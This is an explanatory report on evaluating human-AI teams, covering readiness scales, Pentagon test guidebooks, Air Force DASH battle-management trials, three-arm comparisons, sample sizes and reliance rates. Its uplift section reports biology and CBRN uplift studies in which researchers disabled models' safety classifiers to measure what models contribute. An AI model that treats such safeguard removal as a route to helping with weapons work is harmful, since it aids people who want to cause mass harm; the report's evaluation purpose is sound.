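A developer can't run this test at the start of a project, when there is no aid, simulator or agreed requirement. HFES's *Human Readiness Level Scale in the System Development Process* (2021) puts the work in order by defining nine levels, each requiring a different kind of evidence. The table paraphrases the levels and adds what each could mean for the ferry.

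| Level | Evidence at this level | For the ferry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles of human behaviour and performance | Research on how officers keep watch |
| 2 | Human-centred concepts and guidelines | A sketch of how officer and aid could share the lookout |
| 3 | Requirements for human performance and interaction | The one-mile requirement |
| 4 | Modelling, tests of parts of the task, comparisons of designs | Three alert designs on a laptop |
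| 5 | User evaluation of prototypes in partial simulations | Officers try the prototype on short simulated crossings |
| 6 | Demonstration of the mature design in a realistic simulator or real setting | The full crossing with the wooden boat |
| 7 | Verification in the operational environment with representative users | Ordinary crews use the aid on one ferry |
| 8 | Verification and approval in real operations with the finished system | The final version in regular service, under observation |
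| 9 | Successful use across the full range of operations, with systematic monitoring | All ships and all seasons, with records of how crews use the aid |

*A Primer on the Human Readiness Level Scale (ANSI/HFES 400-2021)* groups levels 1 to 3 as basic research and development, 4 to 6 as technology demonstrations, and 7 to 9 as full-scale testing, production and deployment. Each level comes with questions for the evaluator, exit criteria, and examples of the evidence a project needs to move up.

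Managers can compare the scale with the technology readiness levels that it mirrors. Sandia National Laboratories' *Setting standards* explains that at level 4 on the technology scale, engineers validate a component in the laboratory, while at level 4 on the human scale, they test parts of the user's task and compare designs. If a product has reached level 8 on the technology scale but only level 4 on the human scale, it works, but nobody has shown that its users can operate it.

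The usual cautionary tale is the Stinger, an anti-aircraft missile that a soldier fires from the shoulder. Its designers aimed for a particular probability of destroying the target and assumed perfect operators. Soldiers had to complete 18 steps to fire it, and the probability was 30% lower when they used it. Work at level 4 or 5 would probably have revealed the problem while the design was still cheap to change.

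The Department of Defense has officially adopted the scale. Chris DeLuca, its director of specialty engineering, said that until then the department could not quantify or communicate how mature a system was on the human side. A single number is easy to communicate, but it is based on the kind of evidence a project has. Projects choose their own requirements at level 3, so a developer who sets easy ones can move up the scale quickly.

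### Early and late testing in the Pentagon's guidebooks

Both 2025 guidebooks are for developmental testing, which traditionally came before realistic trials with users, but the department now wants some of that realism earlier. Its AI guidebook advises showing mock-ups to operational users early and often, because their reactions shape both the interface and the plan for using the system. Developmental testers check usability one subsystem at a time, and operational testers later examine the whole system. Engineers should install the AI component in a larger system only after it passes its own tests, and they should add components one at a time so they can trace an unexpected interaction to the change that caused it.

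Before operational testing, reviewers are likely to ask for evidence that operators fully understand how the system is supposed to be used and can promptly stop harmful behaviour. The department recommends then releasing the system in phases, for instance to selected users first. Testing continues in service, with performance thresholds that trigger an intervention. Crews also need new training when the AI's behaviour changes.

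The guidebooks have gaps that matter for human-AI teams. The autonomy guidebook covers systems that act physically, and it excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act". A planning tool for a headquarters therefore falls under the AI guidebook, which leaves emerging questions about generative AI to later editions. The department also admits in the autonomy guidebook that its models and measures of human-autonomy teaming are neither comprehensive nor mature. It insists that evaluating a team takes more than questionnaires about what users think, and it notes that current measures come from tests made for a single use. (The measures themselves raise enough problems to need separate discussion.)

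Simulation is a more awkward gap, because levels 4 to 6 of the readiness scale and the ferry test depend on it heavily. The AI guidebook says that simulations are not ready for realistic testing of AI-enabled systems, and that those the department has already approved for conventional systems will probably need approval again. Small flaws in a simulated radar picture don't mislead a person, but they may make a model behave in ways it never would at sea. Testers can partly avoid this problem by replaying real recordings to the model, though a recording doesn't react when the officer turns the ship.

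### When an update invalidates the results

Suppose the ferry aid passes its test. A month later the developers retrain it on more data, and it makes half as many errors. The earlier result may no longer hold, for two reasons.

Retraining changes a model's outputs in all kinds of situations, so the new version may be wrong where the old one was right, even if its average error rate is lower. The officers have also adapted to the old version. Suppose they have learned that alerts near the harbour wall are false, and they ignore them. If the new version gives alerts there only when there is a real obstacle, officers will go on ignoring them, and the ferry could be less safe with the better model until they notice the difference.

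Test results can go out of date even when the software stays the same. The AI guidebook calls this performance drift and recommends measuring performance continuously, especially after deployment. The cause may be a change in the surroundings or something as small as a dirty camera lens. People may also find new uses for a system. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which the American military developed for fixed targets such as buildings and which crews later worked out how to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could judge for themselves whether the new tactic worked, but the department expects that testers will have to do this for systems without a continuous human operator.

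Systems that keep learning in service are an extreme case, and the department describes them as not yet widespread. A test of such a system gives only "a snapshot" of its performance. The autonomy guidebook gives the example of a vehicle that could get stuck on fallen branches and learn to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable, but it would matter on a dirt road.

The proposed rules for retesting are sound but limited. HFES, like the National Academies committee before it, wants testing to continue as the AI changes. In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense says testers should retest a component after retraining, and developers should track versions of both the model and its training data. It also advises planners to mark each test as one-time, repeated or nearly continuous, so that managers can budget for it.

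There is no rule for how much retesting a given change requires. A company that updates its model every two weeks can't put 20 officers in a simulator each time, and the autonomy guidebook warns that burdensome or outdated testing could delay useful improvements. A workable rule would probably depend on what the update changes. Developers could automatically replay every stored scenario to each new version and call in a few officers wherever its recommendations differ from the previous version's. A change to the interface, the division of work or the operational design domain would require the full test. This would cost less than testing everything with people, but automatic replay would miss the officers' habits at the harbour wall unless a stored scenario covered them.

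### The Air Force's DASH experiments

Since April 2025, the US Air Force has repeatedly tested AI with air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during combat. The test series is called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. An Air Force model divides the managers' command work into 52 decisions, and each of the 2025 events dealt with one of them. An event lasts two weeks and is held at an unclassified site in Las Vegas so that companies and allies can join.

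*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the Air Force's own account, describes the design of the first event. American and Canadian battle managers ran a combat scenario with their usual tools, then a similar but not identical one with prototypes that four companies and a military team had written during the sprint. The prototypes recommended which actions were possible, permissible and desirable against a given target or other object. With them, the team's average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been, and the tools produced three times as many valid solutions. The software's errors were "on par with" those of people. These figures came from an initial analysis, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*.

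In the second event, in July 2025, seven teams built tools that chose weapons for a target. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), based partly on a reporter's visit, describes 45-minute simulations in which developers often sat beside the operators and used their criticism to improve the code. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team leading the series, said the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast.

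But a general on the project gave reporters figures that imply a far larger gain. According to Breaking Defense (2025), people took about 16 minutes to produce three plans and the AI took about eight seconds to produce ten, which makes the AI about 400 times as fast per plan. The two officers were presumably counting different things, and without a definition of the measure, outsiders cannot tell which figure describes the benefit to a commander.

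The number of options is no easier to interpret. The Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense) reports in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. That is about 300 options per problem and three minutes to consider them, which is more than any crew can review. The tools ranked their options, so a battle manager would look at the first few. The important questions are whether those were sound and whether people rejected them when they were not.

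*Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the AI sometimes proposed infrared-guided weapons when the weather was unsuitable for them. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that tools also gave inaccurate results or failed to recognise messages, which he took as a sign that the Air Force should organise its data better. The Air Force said that one change to an algorithm would have raised a company's share of valid recommendations from about 70% to more than 90%. That higher figure is a prediction, since the published accounts do not show that the battle managers tested the changed version.

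At the third event, in September 2025, people took around 19 minutes to write courses of action, and 48% of these were viable (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The AI took less than a minute, and with the best tool 97% were viable. The AI's 97% comes from the best of seven teams, while the 48% describes people's typical performance. Both figures also measure people and the AI separately. Henley does not report how good the battle managers' final plans were after they saw the AI's suggestions, which would be the result for the human-AI team.

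Ohlund reported no hallucinations, which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests. Weather had caused some of the bad plans in the second event, but the simulation could not fully include it in the third, so staff manually announced effects such as a closed airfield. Ohlund said that weather was not a primary focus, although Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the host squadron, said in SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’* that the event had to include it. Either way, the 97% is weak evidence that the tools had overcome the earlier problem.

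The published results cover the first of HFES's three objects much better than the other two. Battle managers could use the tools after little training and found them helpful, but the results do not show how often people caught an invalid recommendation, even though the software's mistakes gave a chance to measure this. The Air Force Research Laboratory's human performance specialists collected data on workload and teamwork in the second event, but the official account gives no numbers. Two weeks is also too short to see whether skills fade.

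One officer said that seeing AI plans that were "about 80% solutions" increased trust in the system. That may be a sensible judgement of a useful first draft, but a tester would still want to know whether the officer found the faulty 20% each time. A tester can't tell from an interview whether trust rose because the system was convenient or because there was evidence that it worked.

In May 2026 the Air Force tested several tools together for the first time. One identified possible actions, the next matched them with weapons or other capabilities, and a third built complete plans around the match. This improved on testing them separately, because a mistake by the first tool can now pass through the other two and reach the battle manager inside a plausible plan. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes airmen and members of the Space Force looking for weak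 points in the AI's logic while the developers sat behind them. The number and quality of plans rose sharply in the second week, and one captain reported completing five or six taskings in the time that one had taken a week earlier. But the developers were changing the software while the operators were getting used to it, so the improvement can't be credited to the software changes or to practice alone. In July 2026 analysts were still working on the data, and Ohlund could describe only "initial trends" (DefenseScoop, *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026).

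On the readiness scale, these events look like level 5, where users evaluate prototypes in simulations of part of their task. They suit that stage well because companies learned within days what battle managers needed, and the Air Force can turn the lessons into requirements. The figures are not evidence for level 7, which requires tests in the operational environment, and they may no longer apply to the tools after another round of coding.

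The Air Force made the scenarios harder in its July 2026 event, which Henley describes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Crews again ran the scenarios with and without the companies' tools, and software displayed measurements of each run as it happened. The rules of engagement changed while the crews were working, which is a good off-normal test because a tool may go on recommending strikes that the new rules forbid. Henley gives no performance figures, so it is unclear whether the crews noticed any such recommendations.

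## Comparing the team with the person alone and the AI alone

Thirteen of the 20 ferry officers acted in time when the aid missed the wooden boat. That is below the company's limit, but it doesn't show whether the aid did any harm. Without the aid, perhaps only 12 officers would have seen the boat in time through the rain and during a radio call, or perhaps 19 would have. To find out, the tester needs a baseline to compare the team's performance with.

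### The three arms

A full comparison has three groups, or arms: people doing the task without the AI, the AI doing it without people, and people doing it with the AI. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least these three arms for studies of dangerous uses of AI, but the design suits any joint human-AI system. Comparing the team with the person alone shows whether the AI helps, and comparing it with the AI alone shows whether the person adds anything or merely passes on the AI's answers.

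People in the person-alone arm should keep the tools they normally have, such as a search engine or a manual, or the baseline will be artificially low. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations for such experiments, they should also get the same screen as the team, with the AI functions switched off, so that the effect of a better layout isn't mistaken for a benefit of the AI. Graders should apply the same criteria to all the work without knowing which arm produced it.

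The tester should assign officers to the study arms at random. If officers could choose, keen or technically minded ones would probably pick the aid, and the tester would be comparing two kinds of officer. In a small study, random assignment can still put most of the veterans in one arm, so the tester first groups people by experience and familiarity with AI, then assigns them at random within each group. The main analysis should count everyone in the arm they were assigned to, including officers in the team arm who ignore the aid, because some officers at sea will ignore it too.

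The rule against hand-picked crews matters even more here than in a pass-or-fail test, because experts score high on their own and leave the AI little to improve, while beginners make almost any AI look useful.

The same people can often make some decisions with the AI and some without it. This needs fewer participants, because the tester compares each person with themselves. But people may remember cases, get used to the simulator, or learn a trick from the AI that they keep using without it. To limit these effects, testers usually have half the participants start with the AI and half without it, and either use different cases of similar difficulty or leave a few weeks between sessions.

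Slower learning is harder to deal with. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies from 2007 to 2024 and found that researchers had paid little attention to how teams improve over the long term. Many published results probably come from people who had only just started working with their AI.

Test cases should be new to the AI as well as to the people. If the developers trained a model on the radar recordings used in the test, the AI alone will score higher than it would at sea, and it will also give the team better advice than it would there. This is especially hard to avoid with language models, since any published case may be in their training data. The safest approach is to write or record new cases, keep them secret and use them once.

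### Complementarity, with an invented example

Complementarity is the case in which the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) gives the usual formal condition in terms of loss, a score for how wrong a set of answers is. The team's loss must be strictly lower than the smaller of the two separate losses. For accuracy, where a higher score is better, the same condition is that this difference is positive:

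gain = team − max(person alone, AI alone)

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) defines a team's gain over the person alone and the AI alone as specific to one task and one set of cases. For example, a ship's bridge crew using AI could show a gain in fog and a loss in clear weather.

Suppose that in a test with yes-or-no decisions, the person alone is right 80% of the time, the AI alone 88%, and the team 85%. The gain is 85 − 88, or minus three percentage points, so there is no complementarity. Compared with the person alone, however, the team is five points better.

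| Baseline | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Team's errors per 1,000 | Difference | A claim the figures would support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 200 | 150 | 25% fewer | The AI makes people more accurate |
| AI alone | 120 | 150 | 25% more | People make the AI less accurate |

Both claims are true. A company selling the AI would probably quote the first row, and a manager who wants to cut staff would quote the second. The right baseline depends on the choice the buyer faces. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, point out that the comparison with the person alone is useful where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Where the AI could decide alone, the buyer also needs to know that the team does three points worse than the AI.

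Even then, average accuracy isn't enough for a comparison, because some errors are worse than others. If the AI's 120 errors include ten collisions and the team's 150 include one, most shipping companies would prefer the team. Testers should decide before the test how much each kind of error counts.

If the person's errors and the AI's were independent in this example, both would be wrong in 2.4% of cases (20% of 12%), and a team that always followed whichever was right would reach 97.6% accuracy. Real errors overlap, so the ceiling is lower. The invented team falls short of it partly through over-reliance and partly through under-reliance, which a tester has to measure separately.

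### How many people the test needs

Suppose the tester wants to show that the team's 85% is really better than the person's 80%. The usual convention is a significance level of 5%, which means that if there is no real difference, the test will wrongly report one 5% of the time. The usual power is 80%, so the test will detect a real five-point difference four times out of five. These conventions correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the number of decisions in each arm:

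n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) ÷ (0.85 − 0.80)² ≈ 900

The formula assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions by the same person are correlated, because a careful person is careful in most cases and a tired one makes mistakes in many. Statisticians call this clustering. If each person makes 30 decisions, 30 people per arm would be enough without clustering. With a correlation of 0.05, the tester has to multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (30 − 1) × 0.05 = 2.45, which brings it to about 2,210 per arm, or 74 people. With only 30 people per arm, the tester would miss a real five-point improvement more than half the time.

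Asking each person for more decisions has limited benefit, since the test would need 48 people per arm even with 300 decisions each. Having the same people work both with and without the AI is more effective. In the best case, where people differ from one another by the same amount in both conditions, 29 people making 30 decisions in each condition would be enough. Comparing the team with the AI alone is harder because the difference is only three points, so it takes about 2,000 decisions per arm before any allowance for clustering. The team's decisions are much harder to collect than the AI's.

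The ferry test recorded one critical decision from each of 20 officers. Thirteen acted in time, a success rate of 65%, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably consistent with the result) of about 43% to 82%. The company can still be fairly sure that the ferry falls short of the 90% it required. A pass would have been less convincing, because if exactly 18 officers had acted in time, the interval would have been about 70% to 97%, and the true success rate could have been far below 90%.

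Experts disagree about whether to guard more against false positives or missed effects. The 33 guidelines recommend a significance level of 0.5% for new claims about the effects of AI, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. For the invented test, this raises the sample from 74 to about 125 people per arm. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues worry more about overlooking a real danger, so for safety studies they keep the 5% level but want at least 95% power, which takes about 122 people per arm. If the question is whether an AI makes officers miss boats, the second policy seems better, because a false alarm would only require another test, while a missed effect could lead to the loss of a ship.

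### What the experiments have found

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update in *AutoAnalysis*. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The update includes only experiments with generative AI, so the two sets of studies hardly overlap. Both analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. A positive value means the team did better.

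| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Measured effects | 370 | 1,955 |
| Team against person alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

As in the invented example, a person working with an AI does better on average than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two does better alone. The shortfall looks larger in the 2026 analysis, but the intervals overlap, so it may not have grown.

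The evidence for the positive result is much stronger than the evidence for the negative one. Of the 451 experiments in the new analysis, only 54 also tested the AI alone, so the rest could not show whether the person added anything. Those 54 may also differ from the rest in other ways. However, smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, a common sign that small studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

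Automating the review can introduce errors. A second AI agent, from a different model family, checked 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and it found no wrong figures among the extracted results. The researchers acknowledge that these checks were small.

An average is also a poor forecast for any one product. In both analyses, more than 90% of the variation between results came from real differences between experiments and not from chance. One experiment in the 2024 analysis shows how large these can be. It used the same experimental design, interface and pool of participants for three tasks, two of which gave opposite results:

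| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points |

The AI was equally accurate on both tasks, but people's accuracy differed between them. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the wider pattern in 2024, when the team beat both the person and the AI if the person was better than the AI (+0.46), but fell short of the AI if the AI was better (−0.54). If that pattern holds, complementarity will become rarer as AI improves, unless designers find better ways to divide the work between people and AI.

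The 2024 analysis also found losses in tasks where people choose between fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where people create text, images or other content, it found a gain (+0.19) that could be due to chance. Showing users an explanation or the AI's confidence had no significant effect. But in the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over the person alone. The researchers treat such findings as hypotheses because they tested many factors without correcting for multiple comparisons.

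Some newer experiments do find complementarity. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) compared people managing stock with the help of a conventional optimisation algorithm, a language model doing the same, and people given the output of both the algorithm and the model. The teams scored 0.534 on average, about 10% higher than the 0.484 scored in the better of the other two conditions (p = 0.0001). The "person alone" also had the algorithm's help, which was sensible if stock managers already work that way.

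### Ways of dividing the work

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and a person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the larger body of evidence available by 2026, dividing the work was associated with better team results relative to both the person alone and the AI alone. This is only a correlation, and experiments that divide the work may have other advantages that explain it.

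*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy it identified was to let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and give people the uncertain ones, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added negligible benefit beyond dividing the cases this way. Testers could therefore add a fourth arm in which the AI and the person handle different cases. This arm may outperform the team, though it might hardly count as a team itself under the strict definition in the Wojton briefing.

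The number of possible arrangements quickly becomes too large to test with people. Singh and Szajnfarber compared some of them in a computer simulation. In the simulation, a drone films the road ahead of an unmanned vehicle, the person or the AI judges whether the road is clear of mines, and one of them picks the route. Each mine the vehicle hits delays it. The simulated AI is fast, but its accuracy varies greatly with the terrain. The simulated person is slower, but their accuracy varies less.

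In one arrangement, the person and the AI split the classification by terrain, with each terrain going to whichever had done better on it. In another, the AI could overrule the person if it was clearly more confident. In a third, the person had to approve the AI's judgement. The person required less confidence from the AI after each correct decision it made, and 20% more after each mine.

The simulated mixtures of human and AI work did not all perform between the two baselines. Enlarging the map while keeping the density of mines constant also greatly changed how well some arrangements did compared with others. A tester therefore can't estimate the team's performance from how the person and the AI each perform alone, or assume that the best arrangement on a small map will be best on a large one.

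The simulated people followed rules that the researchers wrote, so the results don't show how soldiers would behave. According to Singh's thesis, *Why Architectures that Ignore Humans Fail to Satisfy Policy Objectives*, such models are meant to identify which arrangements are worth testing with people and which variables matter most. That is useful if the tests with people then take place. The two researchers' 2025 paper on the arrangements themselves, *Architecting Human-AI Systems for Effective Collaboration and Oversight*, could help testers describe consistently what they are comparing.

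### Software developers in 2025

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran one of the most careful comparisons that include people working without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then decided at random, with even odds, whether the developers could use AI on each task.

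The METR developers defined each task before the coin flip, so the AI could not change what counted as a task. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can increase both even when no more work gets done, for instance by writing longer code or splitting one change into three.

Tasks took developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20%. They could choose not to use AI, so some of them must have misjudged when it would help.

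The slowdown itself is out of date. It was measured in 16 people using tools from early 2025 on large projects they knew extremely well. The gap between what developers felt and what the researchers measured is the more durable finding. It is a reason to be cautious about the DASH interviews, and about any test that relies on asking operators whether the AI helped.

### Uplift studies

AI developers run similar experiments, called uplift studies, to find out how much their models would help someone do harm. The tasks often relate to biological weapons or hacking. Organizations use the term "uplift" differently. According to the 33 guidelines, RAND, an American research institute, uses it for any improvement in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute has used it for what AI adds to the abilities of people who want to do harm. OpenAI has occasionally used it for the difference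 between two versions of a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public study of this kind in a biology laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models. Participants worked without human guidance for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on tasks that together resemble producing a virus. The researchers disabled the models' safety classifiers so that refusals would not hide what the models could contribute.

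Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The models may have helped a little. People who had them reached later stages in 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% in the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling all the tasks after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

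Too few people finished for the main comparison to show much. By the formula above, the trial would have needed about 320 novices in each arm, roughly four times as many as it had, to show that a model had doubled a completion rate of 6.6%. The result is good evidence that models from mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, but weak evidence about subtler effects or current models.

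Results elsewhere vary widely, as shown by the earlier studies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). An OpenAI study with 50 experts and 50 students found at most mild uplift. A trial of two Claude models reported that people did 2.53 times as well with one and 1.70 times as well with the other. In another study, 57 novices working on a computer were 4.16 times as accurate with AI. A task on a screen is much closer than growing cells to what a language model can do alone, which may explain part of the gap.

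Like a team test, an uplift study has people work with an AI and compares them with people who lack it. The two differ mainly in purpose. A ferry company hopes the AI will improve performance a lot, and it wants to know how a typical officer performs. A developer testing for biological risk hopes for no improvement and worries about the most capable and determined user. Because researchers can't ethically ask participants to make a weapon, they use safer substitute tasks, which may not predict how well people would do at making one.

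Most uplift studies also don't test the AI alone. The trial by Hong and colleagues could not sensibly do so because a language model cannot use a pipette. When the task is on a computer, testing the AI alone is possible and informative. If the AI alone does as well as a novice with the AI, the novice's lack of skill offers no protection. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues define two ratios. The uplift ratio divides the team's performance by the person's, and the synergy ratio divides it by the better of the person's and the AI's. In the invented example, the uplift ratio is 85 ÷ 80 = 1.06 and the synergy ratio is 85 ÷ 88 = 0.97.

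Ratios are easy to understand and allow comparisons between different kinds of task, but they depend on what the tester counts. In the same example, the person alone makes 1.33 times as many errors as the team, which sounds much more impressive than 1.06. If people achieve nothing without the AI, the uplift ratio is infinite. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues treat that as a warning that the model has given people a new ability. In a small study, however, a score of zero without the AI may only mean that nobody happened to succeed, so a report should always give the underlying numbers too.

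*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot study, concludes that formal hypothesis testing makes no sense for uplift studies. It favors detailed descriptions of how AI changes what people do, because regulators do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. This is reasonable for an early prototype, when designers need to learn why people struggle, but it would not work for an acceptance test, where a buyer has to decide whether to accept the system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of AI on chemical and biological risks, makes the more modest provisional recommendation that reports of small experiments state clearly what they have the power to show.

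### When nobody works without AI

All these designs need people who work without AI, and some critics doubt that finding them will remain possible or worthwhile. The best evidence for their objection is METR's follow-up. From August 2025, METR (2026) repeated its experiment with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, and the new ones 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero.

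METR considers these figures unreliable because developers' reluctance to work without AI distorted the comparison. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the no-AI tasks. The tasks where AI was most useful were therefore the most likely to be missing, and METR believes the true speedup was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably drove some people away.

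Control groups can also use AI without admitting it or even noticing. Search engines now include AI-generated answers, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists this among the reasons why a comparison group may be less clean than it looks. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run such studies. Interviewees described baselines that shift and models that change during a study. One complained that people confuse how well users can work with an AI today with how well they will do after several years of practice. An experiment can directly measure only how well they work with it today.

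The problem is much smaller where the tester controls the room. Hong and colleagues blocked AI on the laptops and the network, and only four of the 76 people in the internet group reported occasional use of AI tools to study. A ferry simulator is just as easy to control, and officers can't do the task at home. METR's developers chose their own tasks and worked on their own projects. METR's proposals for future studies include fixed tasks, higher pay, and shorter but more intensive experiments.

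The person-alone arm also shows how people perform when the AI is unavailable, which still matters once everyone uses AI. Officers who have sailed with the aid for years still have to keep watch when it fails. But testers must not confuse this performance with the benefit of the AI. Suppose that in the invented example people lose practice and their score without AI drops from 80% to 75%, while the team stays at 85%. The AI's apparent benefit doubles from five points to ten, though the team is no better and people do worse without the AI. To catch this, testers need to keep the original baseline and report the change in the person-alone score separately.

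If nobody would go back to working without AI, current practice may be a more useful baseline. The ferry company could compare the new aid with the old one, as doctors compare a new drug with the standard treatment. This comparison shows whether to switch, but not whether either aid is better than none. Testing the AI alone is still possible and becomes more important as models improve, because the AI by itself may increasingly be the realistic alternative to a team.

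Researchers have also tried methods that need no control group, but these give weaker evidence. In a METR survey in May 2026, respondents estimated that AI had made their work twice as valuable in March 2026 as it would otherwise have been, and 1.3 times as valuable a year earlier. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the developers who had felt faster with AI but were slower. METR has also used transcripts of its staff's work with coding agents to estimate how much time they saved. It divided the time a task would have taken without AI by the time it took with AI, but the time without AI is still a guess.

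Records from ordinary work avoid self-reports but have no control group either, so they can't show how much of a change the AI caused. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from the company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual developers gained from AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change grew several times faster than the gains. The data still suggest that testers should measure the work of the colleagues who check the output, which a test of one person with one AI would miss.

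An organisation that is about to introduce a tool anyway can create a comparison group by introducing it in phases, one of the solutions that Paskov and colleagues collected from their interviews. If the ferry company drew lots to decide which ships got the new aid first, the other ships would serve as the baseline for a few months, and nobody would have to give up a tool they already had.

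## Measuring trust, awareness and workload

In the invented test of yes-or-no decisions, the person alone was right 80% of the time, the AI alone 88% and the team 85%. A designer who wants to improve the team can't tell from those numbers whether people followed bad advice or ignored good advice, which need different remedies. To find out, the tester has to record what people did with each answer the AI gave.

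### Two teams with the same score

Suppose the test has 1,000 cases, and the AI is right in 880 and wrong in 120. People accept 814 of the right answers and reject the other 66. They accept 84 of the wrong answers and reject 36. Because each decision is yes or no, rejecting a wrong answer produces the right one, so the team gets 814 + 36 = 850 cases right, or 85%. The two kinds of mistake can then have rates of their own:

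over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers = 84 ÷ 120 = 70%

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers = 66 ÷ 880 = 7.5%

Over-reliance looks about nine times as bad as under-reliance, but it causes 84 errors compared with 66, because the AI is right far more often than it is wrong. If people accepted every right answer and changed nothing else, the team's accuracy would rise to 91.6%, while catching every wrong answer instead would raise it to 93.4%.

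The same counts show why the team does worse than the AI alone. People overruled the AI 102 times, correcting 36 errors but turning 66 correct answers into wrong ones. The net loss of 30 cases in 1,000 accounts for the three-point shortfall. In a yes-or-no task, people improve on the AI only if more than half of their rejections are justified, and here about 35% are.

Another team could reach the same score by a different route:

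| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 814 | 760 |
| Right answers rejected | 66 | 120 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 84 | 30 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 36 | 90 |
| Cases the team gets right | 850 | 850 |
| Over-reliance rate | 70% | 25% |
| Under-reliance rate | 7.5% | 13.6% |

If accepting a wrong answer means a collision and rejecting a right one means a needless detour, Team B is much safer. Team A needs help spotting bad advice. The display could warn officers when the ferry enters conditions that were rare in the training data, and their training could include wrong recommendations. Team B rejects too much good advice. The aid's designers could cut false alarms, show how often the aid has been right in similar conditions, or show which vessel prompted each recommendation so officers can check it quickly.

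Team A needs training in when to doubt the aid, because telling them to be more sceptical in general would probably backfire. If the officers rejected an extra ten percentage points of both right and wrong answers, they would catch 12 more errors but also reject 88 more good answers. Their score would fall to 77.4%, which is worse than people manage alone.

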